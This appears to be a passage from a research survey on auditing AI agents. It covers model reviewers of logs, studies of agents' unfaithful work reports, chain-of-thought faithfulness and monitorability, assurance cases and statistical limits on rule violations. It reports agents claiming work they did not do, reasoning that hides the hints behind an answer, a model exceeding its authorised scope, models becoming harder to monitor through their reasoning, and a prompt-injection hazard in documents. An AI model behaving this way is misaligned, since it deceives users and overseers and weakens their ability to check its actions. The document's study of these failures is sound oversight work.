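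A careful selection of true facts can also mislead. Suppose the phone company's agent asks a second agent about a customer's data use, and the second agent reports only the three busiest days of the month. Each figure is correct and nothing in the conversation contradicts it, so a top-up based on those figures could pass the support test and break no rule about events. Huang acknowledges that none of the methods in the framework detects this. A checker would need to know where the figures came from and what the second agent left out, and someone would first have to write a rule requiring the full total.

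## Human and model reviewers, and the agent's own explanations

Some policy requirements can't be turned into exact rules, so a reviewer has to read the record and judge it. Increasingly, that reviewer is another model. Dykstra observes that agents work too fast and produce too much for review processes built around human output. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports that one advanced agent now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use by outside customers of its model GPT-6 Astra.

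A reviewer may have to establish what the agent did, what went wrong, and whether the record can be trusted. A reviewer who does the first two well may still fail at the third.

### Right answers, overrated evidence

Dai and colleagues put all three questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model read the logs of 140 coding runs, one at a time. It also received the output of the failing test from before each run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models were asked to list the agent's steps, name the software fault the agent was working on, and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

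With access to the logs, the three reviewer models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the final code, none exceeded 17%, so the logs clearly help. These figures are the majority verdicts of three grader models, and under the strictest grader the first three fall to 72%, 49% and 59%. Five human volunteers each read one run per task. A majority of them named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks, but only 41 of their 70 individual answers were right.

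In a typical run, the models listed only 33–40% of the agent's distinct actions on the relevant files, but they rarely invented any.

The models also had to quote the passages they relied on. For each log format, a fixed rule located the quoted passage and labelled it by its author. In one log, a tool's output reports that a test file is unchanged, and the agent then writes that all checks pass. The rule labels the agent's sentence as narration and the tool output as corroborated, the label for any passage the agent didn't write. This standard is lenient because the harness recorded the output. A passage counts as witnessed only if someone outside the harness wrote it. Five people checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 82.

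The models labelled their own quotations in the same way, and all three overrated them.

| Reader | Named the fault | Corroborated, according to the rule | Corroborated, according to the reader | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 46 points |

Only 16–22% of the quotations were witnessed, and all came from the test output and code changes that the researchers had supplied. Depending on the model, 4–15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material. The overstatement recurred in new runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers had predicted a gap of at least 10 points and found a gap of 30 points.

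A firm that uses a model to review logs should therefore disregard the model's own rating of its evidence. It can instead ask for exact quotations and have a program check whether each one appears in the logs and who wrote it.

### Spotting an altered record

For the question about alterations, the readers judged 115 original records and 115 copies with one change each, but never saw the two versions side by side. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three judging each record.

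A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reader who flags every record finds every altered one. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates, assuming that one record in ten is altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
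| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but under this assumption more than four in five of its alarms would be false. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful reader, though it missed half of the alterations.

Dai and colleagues refined their alterations over five rounds, so cruder ones would be easier to find. A Claude model that saw both versions picked the altered one 84% of the time at the start and 57.5% of the time at the end. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so their results may not carry over to professional investigators.

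Missing entries are harder to notice than invented ones. The volunteers flagged 35% of the copies with an omission and 46% of those with an invented entry. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek judged whether logs were faithful accounts of their runs. Claude called 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it flagged honest logs more often than incomplete ones.

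The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked Claude whether a log was faithful, it flagged all 14 logs that contained an invented sentence about a test run. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A reviewer asked to summarise a run may therefore pass on a false entry that they would have caught if asked to look for one.

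Giving the models the outside log as well didn't improve their answers. The share of runs in which they named the fault changed by two points or less, and in the GPT-5.5 runs Claude's share fell by six. They did quote more witnessed material, 12 points more for Claude and 5 for each of the others. But most of what they quoted from the outside log repeated the agent's own words, and an independent copy of a statement such as "all checks pass" proves only that the agent wrote it.

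Dai and colleagues didn't ask the models to look for alterations using both logs, so this result doesn't show that an outside log is useless to a reader. A program made that comparison and found most of the alterations, as described above. Matching entries is mechanical, so it seems sensible to have a program do it and people or models interpret the differences.

### What agents report about their own work

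When an agent finishes, it usually writes a report, and many users read nothing else. The report is a different kind of evidence from the log because the agent is summarizing its own work, and it can leave things out or overstate what it did even if the harness logged every action correctly.

Unfaithful reports are common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each claim with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

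Agents' inaccurate claims of success often accompany real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix. The service was healthy, but it was still running the version without the fix. A reviewer who checked only for passing tests or a healthy service would have accepted both reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

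Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a simpler kind of false report under controlled conditions. They asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. A program counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model.

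In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It still claimed a complete review in 53% of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 28%, and admitted it in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

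Reports of failure deserve more trust than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the agent claimed completion in all nine unsupported final reports. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but an agent has less to gain from falsely reporting failure, just as an operator has less to gain from faking log entries that count against it.

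A model's confident tone is not evidence that it is right. Dykstra points out that people signal the limits of their understanding by hedging or saying they don't know, whereas models write almost equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

Models can be good at checking reports against logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report and checks it against the records. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with the same model given only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

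| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim detector | 87% | 91% |
| General request | 60% | 79% |

This is much better than the models' performance on altered logs, probably because the detector has two accounts to compare. The test may overstate its performance somewhat, since the same researchers developed the detector and labelled the claims. Some disagreements between the detector and the researchers were matters of judgement. In one case, the detector flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

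Both studies treat the log as the truth, but a match between report and log does not show that either is accurate.

### What reasoning text can show

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the harness can save this text. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into how the person reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

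In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

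These percentages may overstate the problem. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one alternative, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. If the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

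A reviewer has a more practical concern, which researchers call monitorability. This is how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors from its reasoning.

Models seem to be getting harder to monitor through their reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this poor control as reassuring, since it means models can't easily hide things from a monitor. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and was less monitorable overall. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring,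 and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

Models may well continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and control what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on the results, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. In December, the AI Security Institute reported from its own testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

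There is still a good case for keeping reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor it alongside other safety methods, even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It can give a reviewer leads that a list of actions can't. For example, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Exame reports that the models did so in 57–84% of attempts in one test, depending on the model, but in only 5–24% of the real coding sessions analysed. A reviewer who reads such a suspicion in a test run has reason to doubt that the agent would behave the same way in real use.

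Reasoning text can also contradict a later explanation. The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the authorised scope of a simulated security task. Astra often recognised the scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. If an operator later claimed that the agent had not been told its limits, the saved text would be strong evidence against that claim.

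A claim about an action shouldn't rest on reasoning text alone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that an action was harmless, because the model may have left out what mattered.

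Seeing an agent's reasoning can even make a reviewer worse at finding violations. In another simulation by the AI Security Institute, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the drop in detection. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. However, other researchers found situations in which the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

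A cautious reviewer could judge the actions first, write down the verdict, and only then read the agent's reasoning for leads to check against other records. If a plausible explanation then changed the reviewer's mind, there would still be a record of the first verdict. Nobody has explained the failure the institute found, so it's uncertain whether this would prevent others like it.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about intent

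Suppose an agent reports that it reviewed all 40 files, but its log shows that it opened only 31. A reviewer with a complete log can settle whether the agent reported work that it didn't do, since that is a question about behaviour. Claiming that the agent lied to the user goes further, to intent. It also requires that the agent, in some sense, knew it hadn't reviewed all the files and meant the user to believe it had.

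Smyth and colleagues defined false reports so that they wouldn't have to infer intent, and they offer two possible explanations for them. The people or programs grading the model's work in training may have been unable to tell a convincing report from completed work, so the model may have learned to produce convincing reports. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only in harder tasks. They didn't test which explanation is right.

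Both explanations could produce the same log and final report. No sound decision rule can use those records to support one and reject the other, by the two-worlds proof above. Adding the reasoning text helps only if it would differ between the two cases and the reviewer has reason to trust it.

Experiments across many runs can provide better evidence about causes, because researchers can change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. In the institute's test of Astra, the model went beyond its scope much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. This suggests that ambiguous instructions contributed to the behaviour, even though the model often recognised the scope in its reasoning. Such results describe an agent's general tendencies, but can't show why it acted as it did in a particular run.

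A reviewer can often replace a claim about intent with a narrower one that the records can confirm or refute. For example, "the agent knowingly ignored the restriction" could become "the agent's reasoning text mentioned the restriction before the agent sent the email". The second claim covers only the order of two recorded events. If true, it shows that the restriction reached the agent, but it doesn't establish knowledge or motive.

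Many decisions require no more than this. If an agent has emailed a confidential file to a newspaper, the firm can warn the client and suspend the agent's access without knowing why the agent sent it. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions may help if the agent misread its task, but they are less likely to help if training rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

### Models that review assurance arguments

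Reviewers also have to judge the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. In an assurance case, engineers set out that reasoning as a structured argument. The safety case for an air traffic control system, for example, may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Human reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may check its presentation instead of its content.

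Yu and colleagues tested whether models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from them, and had four models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models detected and described some real problems, but they sometimes hallucinated or made comments too generic to be useful to the engineers. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

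All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. The scores also measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not how many flaws they found. A better test would plant known flaws in some arguments, leave others sound, and report both detections and false alarms, as Dai and colleagues did for logs.

Even a perfect review of an argument wouldn't establish that the evidence cited in the argument is true. A model's approval also doesn't make anyone responsible for the conclusion. Dykstra notes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, whereas no one is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation assigns that responsibility. A firm that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore name a person who is responsible for accepting its verdict.

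## Combining the evidence into an assurance case

A human or model reviewer can only assess the reasoning behind a claim if someone has written it down. The firm with the document agent may have gateway logs, grants, test results and a rule checker's report, but none of these alone shows that the firm should let the agent keep sending emails. An assurance case supplies the argument from such evidence to a conclusion. Engineers usually call it a safety case if the conclusion is about safety.

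The auditable claims discussed earlier are about past actions. An assurance case usually has to justify a claim about future behaviour as well, so its author must explain why evidence from past runs and tests will still apply.

### The parts of a case

ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes the main parts of an assurance case. The person writing the case starts with a top-level goal and breaks it down into claims about properties the system must have. Evidence supports the most specific claims, and an argument explains why the evidence or the lower claims justify the claim above them. Context defines the scope of a claim, such as who will use the system and where. Assumptions are claims that the writer accepts without further support.

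Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain the claims, called "goals", parallelograms contain the strategies for breaking them down, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three kinds of element. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an argument in CAE as the rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim. The choice of notation matters less than making each step specific. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* presents a simplified version of GSN in which a broad goal can't link directly to evidence. For example, "our system is explainable" must first be broken down into more specific claims, because it doesn't say to whom the system is explainable.

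A small assurance case for the document agent might look like this. The one difference from Zhao's example is that the firm has since changed its gateway to check for a grant before delivering an email.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Every email with an attachment that the agent sends to an external address has a grant that names its recipient and attachment |
| Context | Agent version 2.4.1 with its present model, prompt, tools and permissions; policy P-7, version 3 |
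| Strategy | Show that emails can leave only through the gateway, that the gateway refuses emails without a grant, and that grants come from people |
| Subclaim 1 | The agent can't send email except through the gateway |
| Evidence for 1 | Network settings; failed attempts to reach webmail sites and outside mail servers from the agent's machine |
| Subclaim 2 | The gateway refuses any such email without a valid, matching grant |
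| Evidence for 2 | Tests with missing, expired and altered grants |
| Subclaim 3 | The authorization server issues a grant only after a signed-in person approves the recipient and attachment |
| Evidence for 3 | The server's settings; tests in which the agent requests a grant without a person's approval |
| Assumptions | Employees don't share accounts; the gateway and the server keep working as they did in the tests |

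A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may show that a claim is false. For example, tx-23, the email without a grant, showed that subclaim 2 was false before the firm changed the gateway. A defeater may also cast doubt on the evidence, for example if the engineers tested a copy of the gateway with different settings. Or it may reveal a gap between the evidence and the claim, for example if the engineers tried twenty webmail sites but the agent could use another. A client would probably also object that the top claim still leaves out the text of the emails.

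*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a longer case, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case splits the harm into two pathways, depending on whether the agent's code goes into the company's products. Some of its steps break a claim into parts, and others substitute one claim for another. The email case does both, since its strategy breaks the top claim into three parts and its tests may substitute a copy of the gateway for the live one. The RobotCorp case also states a warrant for each of these steps, which is what the step depends on. For the copied gateway, the warrant would be that the copy and the live gateway have the same software and settings, which a reviewer could then check.

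Some engineers build the whole case around doubts, a method called eliminative argumentation. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes how they gain confidence in a claim by finding and eliminating defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For instance, the firm could block webmail sites and then look for another way around the gateway. The method can remove only the doubts that someone has thought of, so a long list of eliminated defeaters may still omit the important one.

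### Where agents break the method's assumptions

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers could usually rely on five conditions, all of which an AI agent can break.

| What safety engineers assume | How an agent can break the assumption | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a fixed boundary | A provider updates the model behind the agent without telling the firm | Tie each claim to a named configuration |
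| Engineers can list the hazards in advance | Testers discover only in trial use that text in a document can redirect the agent | Keep searching for hazards and add each one to the case |
| The environment is known | An agent tested on the firm's own documents starts reading files from strangers | Limit the claim to tested conditions; outside them, stop the agent or hand over to a person |
| Evidence outlasts small changes | An engineer edits one line of the prompt and the agent stops asking for approval | Give evidence an expiry date and a list of changes that invalidate it |
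| The system doesn't produce its own evidence | A coding agent misreads a task, then writes both the program and its tests from the same misreading | Find out which pieces of evidence share a source, and obtain some from outside the agent |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that older safety cases already cover probabilistic risks, human operators and conditions that drift over time. Safety cases for AI agents differ more in when the uncertainty arises. Airlines can freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas a firm may learn what its agent can do only after deployment, and a supplier may change the agent at any time.

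For hazards that engineers can't list in advance, Lee and colleagues propose a pattern that makes discovering them part of the case. Suppose testers plant an instruction in a document and the document agent obeys it. The engineers would explain the failure, add a filter, and measure how often the attack still succeeds. The case would then include the explanation, the filter and an upper limit on the remaining failure rate. This is a sensible way to deal with known attacks, but the measured rate provides little evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. The case therefore also needs an argument that containment, such as the gateway check, works whatever the document contains.

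Limiting a claim to tested conditions works only if the firm can tell when the agent has left them. A program can easily enforce a fixed limit, such as a list of permitted tools, but not a limit such as "documents like those in the test", because both the monitor and the agent may fail to detect an unusual document. Fixed limits are therefore probably a better basis for claims wherever the agent can still do its job within them.

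Outside evidence is hardest to obtain when agents do most of the engineering. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, points out that an agent's code, specification, tests and simulations may all come from the same model family or the same mistaken interpretation. An assurance case that relies on all four may then contain the same error four times. Britto proposes software to track these shared origins, but describes the architecture as a hypothesis and hasn't implemented it.

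### Templates and the one pattern with a trial

Writing a case from scratch takes expertise that most firms deploying agents don't have. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, each of which combines a type of claim, a form of argument and suitable kinds of evidence. They based the templates on a review of 112 studies, mostly about AI safety cases, and found three recurring weaknesses. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than a baseline without stating how good the baseline was. Many didn't specify how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence had to be. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates require an author to state how good the baseline is, set these standards for evidence and link claims to monitoring.

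Lee and colleagues combine the templates into four patterns for common problems: hazards that engineers discover over time, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and thresholds that may conflict. They tried only the pattern for tasks with no known right answer, using a government's evaluation of tenders in which two people normally score each bid. An AI system based on GPT-4o replaced one of them, and the claim was that the person and the AI system together would be at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

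The trial used 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency averaged 2.8% for a person and the AI system, compared with 3.0% for two people, so the difference in risk was

$$\Delta R = 2.8\% - 3.0\% = -0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The inconsistency rate was also below the acceptance limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, which seems too strong. A low inconsistency rate does not show that decisions are correct, because two reviewers who make the same mistake still agree. The trial also involved no real tenders and no agent acting on live systems. It shows that the template can organise a comparison, but provides little evidence that a completed template leads to the right decision.

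The pattern for changing systems is more relevant to agents, but it remains untested. Its top claim is that the system is still acceptably safe after an update. To support this claim, the firm would show that the update followed a controlled process, that the new version did no worse on safety tests than the old one, and that measurements from live use stayed within limits set beforehand.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If the firm accepts a rise of half a percentage point in unapproved emails with each update, ten updates could add five points without any single comparison failing. The firm should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline. A result of "no statistically significant decline" may also mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

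### Evidence with an expiry date

Engineers update a dynamic assurance case whenever the system or its surroundings change. These updates address what *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls evidence decay, in which a claim made at release can become outdated even though the system never fails a release test. New tools, accumulated memory, a different mix of tasks and an ageing benchmark can all cause it. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where a change in calibration or in how people behave around the machine can undermine a claim that was well supported at first.

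Repeating every test after every change would be safe but expensive. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the configuration and conditions in which it was produced, who is responsible for it, when it is due for review, and which changes invalidate it. The configuration includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring. A change may have no effect on the evidence, require a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or require a new test, depending on the size of the change and what the evidence relies on.

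Applied to the email case, such a register might lead to the following decisions.

| Change | Evidence that emails can't bypass the gateway | Evidence that the gateway refuses emails without a grant | Evidence that grants come from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Web browser added to the tools | Retest | No effect | No effect |
| Gateway software updated | Review | Retest | No effect |
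| New sign-in system | No effect | No effect | Retest |

The new model calls for a review because the earlier tests may have relied on what the old model tried. The change makes no difference if the network blocks every route except the gateway, but a more capable model might find a route that the testers missed. The gateway's own tests remain valid because its check of the grant doesn't depend on the model.

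These decisions can be wrong if the list of dependencies is incomplete. If nobody recorded that a test relied on the agent's memory file, a change to that file wouldn't trigger a review. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) classifies evidence after a change as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown, and permits reuse only if the dependencies are unchanged and the list of them is complete. For example, replacing a model may invalidate a code review that the model helped with, but not a cryptographically verified record of how the software was built.

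Withdrawing a claim has no effect on the agent unless the firm also withdraws the permission that depended on it. Britto proposes that an agent's authority should shrink automatically when evidence lapses and expand again only once the evidence is restored. An agent might still be allowed to prepare a software change, but not to merge it. The gateway could hold the document agent's external emails until someone has repeated the tests. Dykstra suggests measuring invalidation latency, in effect the time between a change and the withdrawal of the claims it undermines. If a supplier replaces the model on Monday and the firm notices on Thursday, the agent has acted for three days with permissions based on evidence about a different deployment.

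The evidence that any of this works in practice is thin:

- *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on whether software can adjust an agent's authority after relevant changes and leave it alone after unrelated ones. The experiment omits the intermediate case, in which a change is relevant but shouldn't alter the agent's authority. That is probably where mistakes are most likely.
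- Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose continuous monitoring modelled on cybersecurity. Their framework scored as ready for this use, but on a benchmark they had designed themselves. They also mapped Australian AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which illustrates the method on a real product.
- *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) would give a coding agent only the evidence needed for its current task. It acknowledges that nobody has measured the expected savings in context and repeated checks.

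Lee and colleagues also warn that continuous updating could produce more evidence than anyone can verify, and that there are no common standards for revising the arguments automatically. For now, a small firm might do better with a short register and a rule that any change not listed in it suspends the claim.

### A ledger for evidence of different strengths

Lupo and colleagues combine evidence by converting each result to success or failure, then aggregating the results, first for each claim and then for the whole system. This makes a large organisation easier to monitor, but it can hide differences in the strength of the evidence. For example, a test in which no violation occurred and a gate that makes the violation impossible both count as "success".

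Huang's assurance ledger keeps these differences visible. Each row is an obligation, written as

$$r = (\Sigma, \varphi, \mathrm{App}_r, \kappa)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the deployment, $\varphi$ the rule, $\mathrm{App}_r$ the condition under which a run puts the rule to the test, and $\kappa$ the contract, which states what kind of evidence would be enough. There are three types of contract.

| Contract | What it requires | Example |
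|---|---|---|
| Exact | The rule holds in every possible run of the deployment, under stated assumptions | The agent can never restore a phone line after a record shows an ended contract |
| Suite | The rule applied in at least a stated number of runs in a named test set, and the agent never broke it | The agent never sold more than 2 GB at once in the 181 test runs with a data sale |
| Risk | The probability of a violation is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence, for a stated distribution of runs | With 95% confidence, the agent breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of runs on next month's tasks |

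An obligation is established if the evidence concerns the right deployment and satisfies the contract. It is addressed but not established if the firm has a method that could provide such evidence, and that method found a violation, hasn't been run, or depends on an unresolved assumption. It is unaddressed if no method in use could provide the evidence. The ledger also gives the reason for each gap, so a reader can tell a check that nobody ran from one that found nothing.

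The table shows part of the ledger for the telephone agent discussed earlier, which Huang examined in 456 test runs.

| Obligation | Deployment | Contract | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the twenty rules | Original | Suite | Established | Each applied in at least 83 runs, with no violation |
| The other thirteen rules | Original | Suite | Addressed, not established | At least one violation of each |
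| No restoration after a record of an ended contract | With gate | Exact | Established, under assumptions | The gate refuses every such call |
| The other nineteen rules | With gate | Suite | Addressed, not established | No runs with the gate |
| No restoration if the contract has actually ended | Both | Exact | Unaddressed | No method can check the true state of the contract |
| Limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Both | Risk | Unaddressed | No method provides an upper limit |

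Huang's suite contract requires a rule to have applied in at least one run, so the label "Established" in the first row could by itself describe very weak evidence. The rules here applied in at least 83 runs each, but a reader needs that number as well as the status.

The contract rule is established for the deployment with the gate, but the original deployment violated it 30 times. In the ledger, the gate's guarantee can't be combined with the seven rules that passed to claim that the agent now follows eight rules, because the results concern different deployments. The original agent can still restore the line, and no recorded run shows what the agent with the gate would do after a refusal. It might retry with another tool or tell the customer that the line works.

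Under this strict standard, adding one gate leaves the firm with no established evidence for the other nineteen rules. A reasonable compromise would be to argue explicitly that the earlier evidence transfers to the system with the gate. In the 426 runs without a forbidden restoration, the gate would have had nothing to refuse, so those runs should have gone the same way with it installed. The firm would have to show that the gate changes nothing else, such as the agent's prompt or response times. It would then need new runs mainly for cases in which the gate intervenes.

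### What the numbers can support

Risk contracts require probabilities, and the most readily available figure is usually how often an agent fails its tasks. That figure leaves out violations in runs that otherwise succeed. Let $F$ be the event that a run fails the outcome check, $V$ that it breaks a rule, and $B$ that it breaks a rule but passes the outcome check. Every run that breaks a rule either fails the check or belongs to $B$, so

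$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(B)$$

Suppose a firm shows that at most 5% of runs fail and, by auditing a sample of runs, that at most 3% pass the check despite a violation. The probability of a violation is then at most 8%. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of being wrong add up to at most 5%. Without the audit, the firm would have no useful limit on violations, because an agent could complete every task and break the rule every time, giving $\Pr(F) = 0$ and $\Pr(V) = 1$.

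In the telephone runs, 22 of the 30 violations of the contract rule were in $B$, so they would have remained even if engineers had fixed every run that failed the check. More outcome tests would make the estimate of $\Pr(F)$ more precise but would not estimate $\Pr(B)$.

Finding no violations doesn't establish a probability of zero either. One of Huang's rules allows at most one tool call per message, and the agent followed it in all 456 runs. These runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. If a violation occurs on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 114 independent tasks is $(1-p)^{114}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

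$$(1-p)^{114} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 2.6\%$$

Treating all 456 runs as independent would give about 0.66%, which looks almost four times better. But an agent that handles a task correctly once is likely to do so again, so three more attempts at the same task add less information than three new tasks would, and none if the agent behaves identically every time. Huang therefore uses the number of tasks. Even the 2.6% figure would apply to a live service only if its tasks resembled a random sample from the same source as the 114, and a benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of the requests a phone company receives from customers.

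Limits for several rules also add up. Five rules with a limit of 2.6% each have a combined limit of 13%, but with only 75% confidence, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. To reach 95% confidence overall, the firm could require 99% for each rule, which raises the limit per rule to about 4.0% and the combined limit to about 20%. Adding the limits allows for any relationship between the violations, so the true probability may be much lower, but the firm can't claim a lower figure without further evidence.

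A firm would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule on fewer than one task in a thousand. Some statistical methods estimate the probability of rare events with fewer runs by restarting from points where trouble has begun to develop. Huang notes that recorded runs cannot be restarted this way, and that the method he considers gives a lower bound on the probability of failure, whereas a risk contract requires an upper bound. A gate may therefore be more practical than testing for rare but serious violations, provided the rule is exact enough for a program to enforce.

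### When two methods are one witness

Reviewers tend to be more confident when several methods agree, and they should be if the methods could have disagreed. The outcome check and the warning monitor both flagged 161 of the 456 telephone runs, against about 93 expected if they had flagged runs independently. The expected number follows from their totals of 231 and 183 flagged runs:

$$456 \times \frac{231}{456} \times \frac{183}{456} \approx 93$$

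Huang trained the monitor on the outcome check's verdicts, including any mistaken ones, so the two should count as one piece of evidence in an assurance case. The large overlap alone would not make their agreement worthless, because two good instruments that measure the same fault should also agree more often than chance.

By comparison, the rule checker and the outcome check flagged 178 of the same runs, close to the 171 expected by chance. The rule checker also flagged 95 runs that no other method did. It measures something different, but the low overlap doesn't prove that it works well. A method that flagged runs at random would also overlap about as much as chance predicts. A reviewer needs to know how each method produced its verdicts as well as how often the methods agree.

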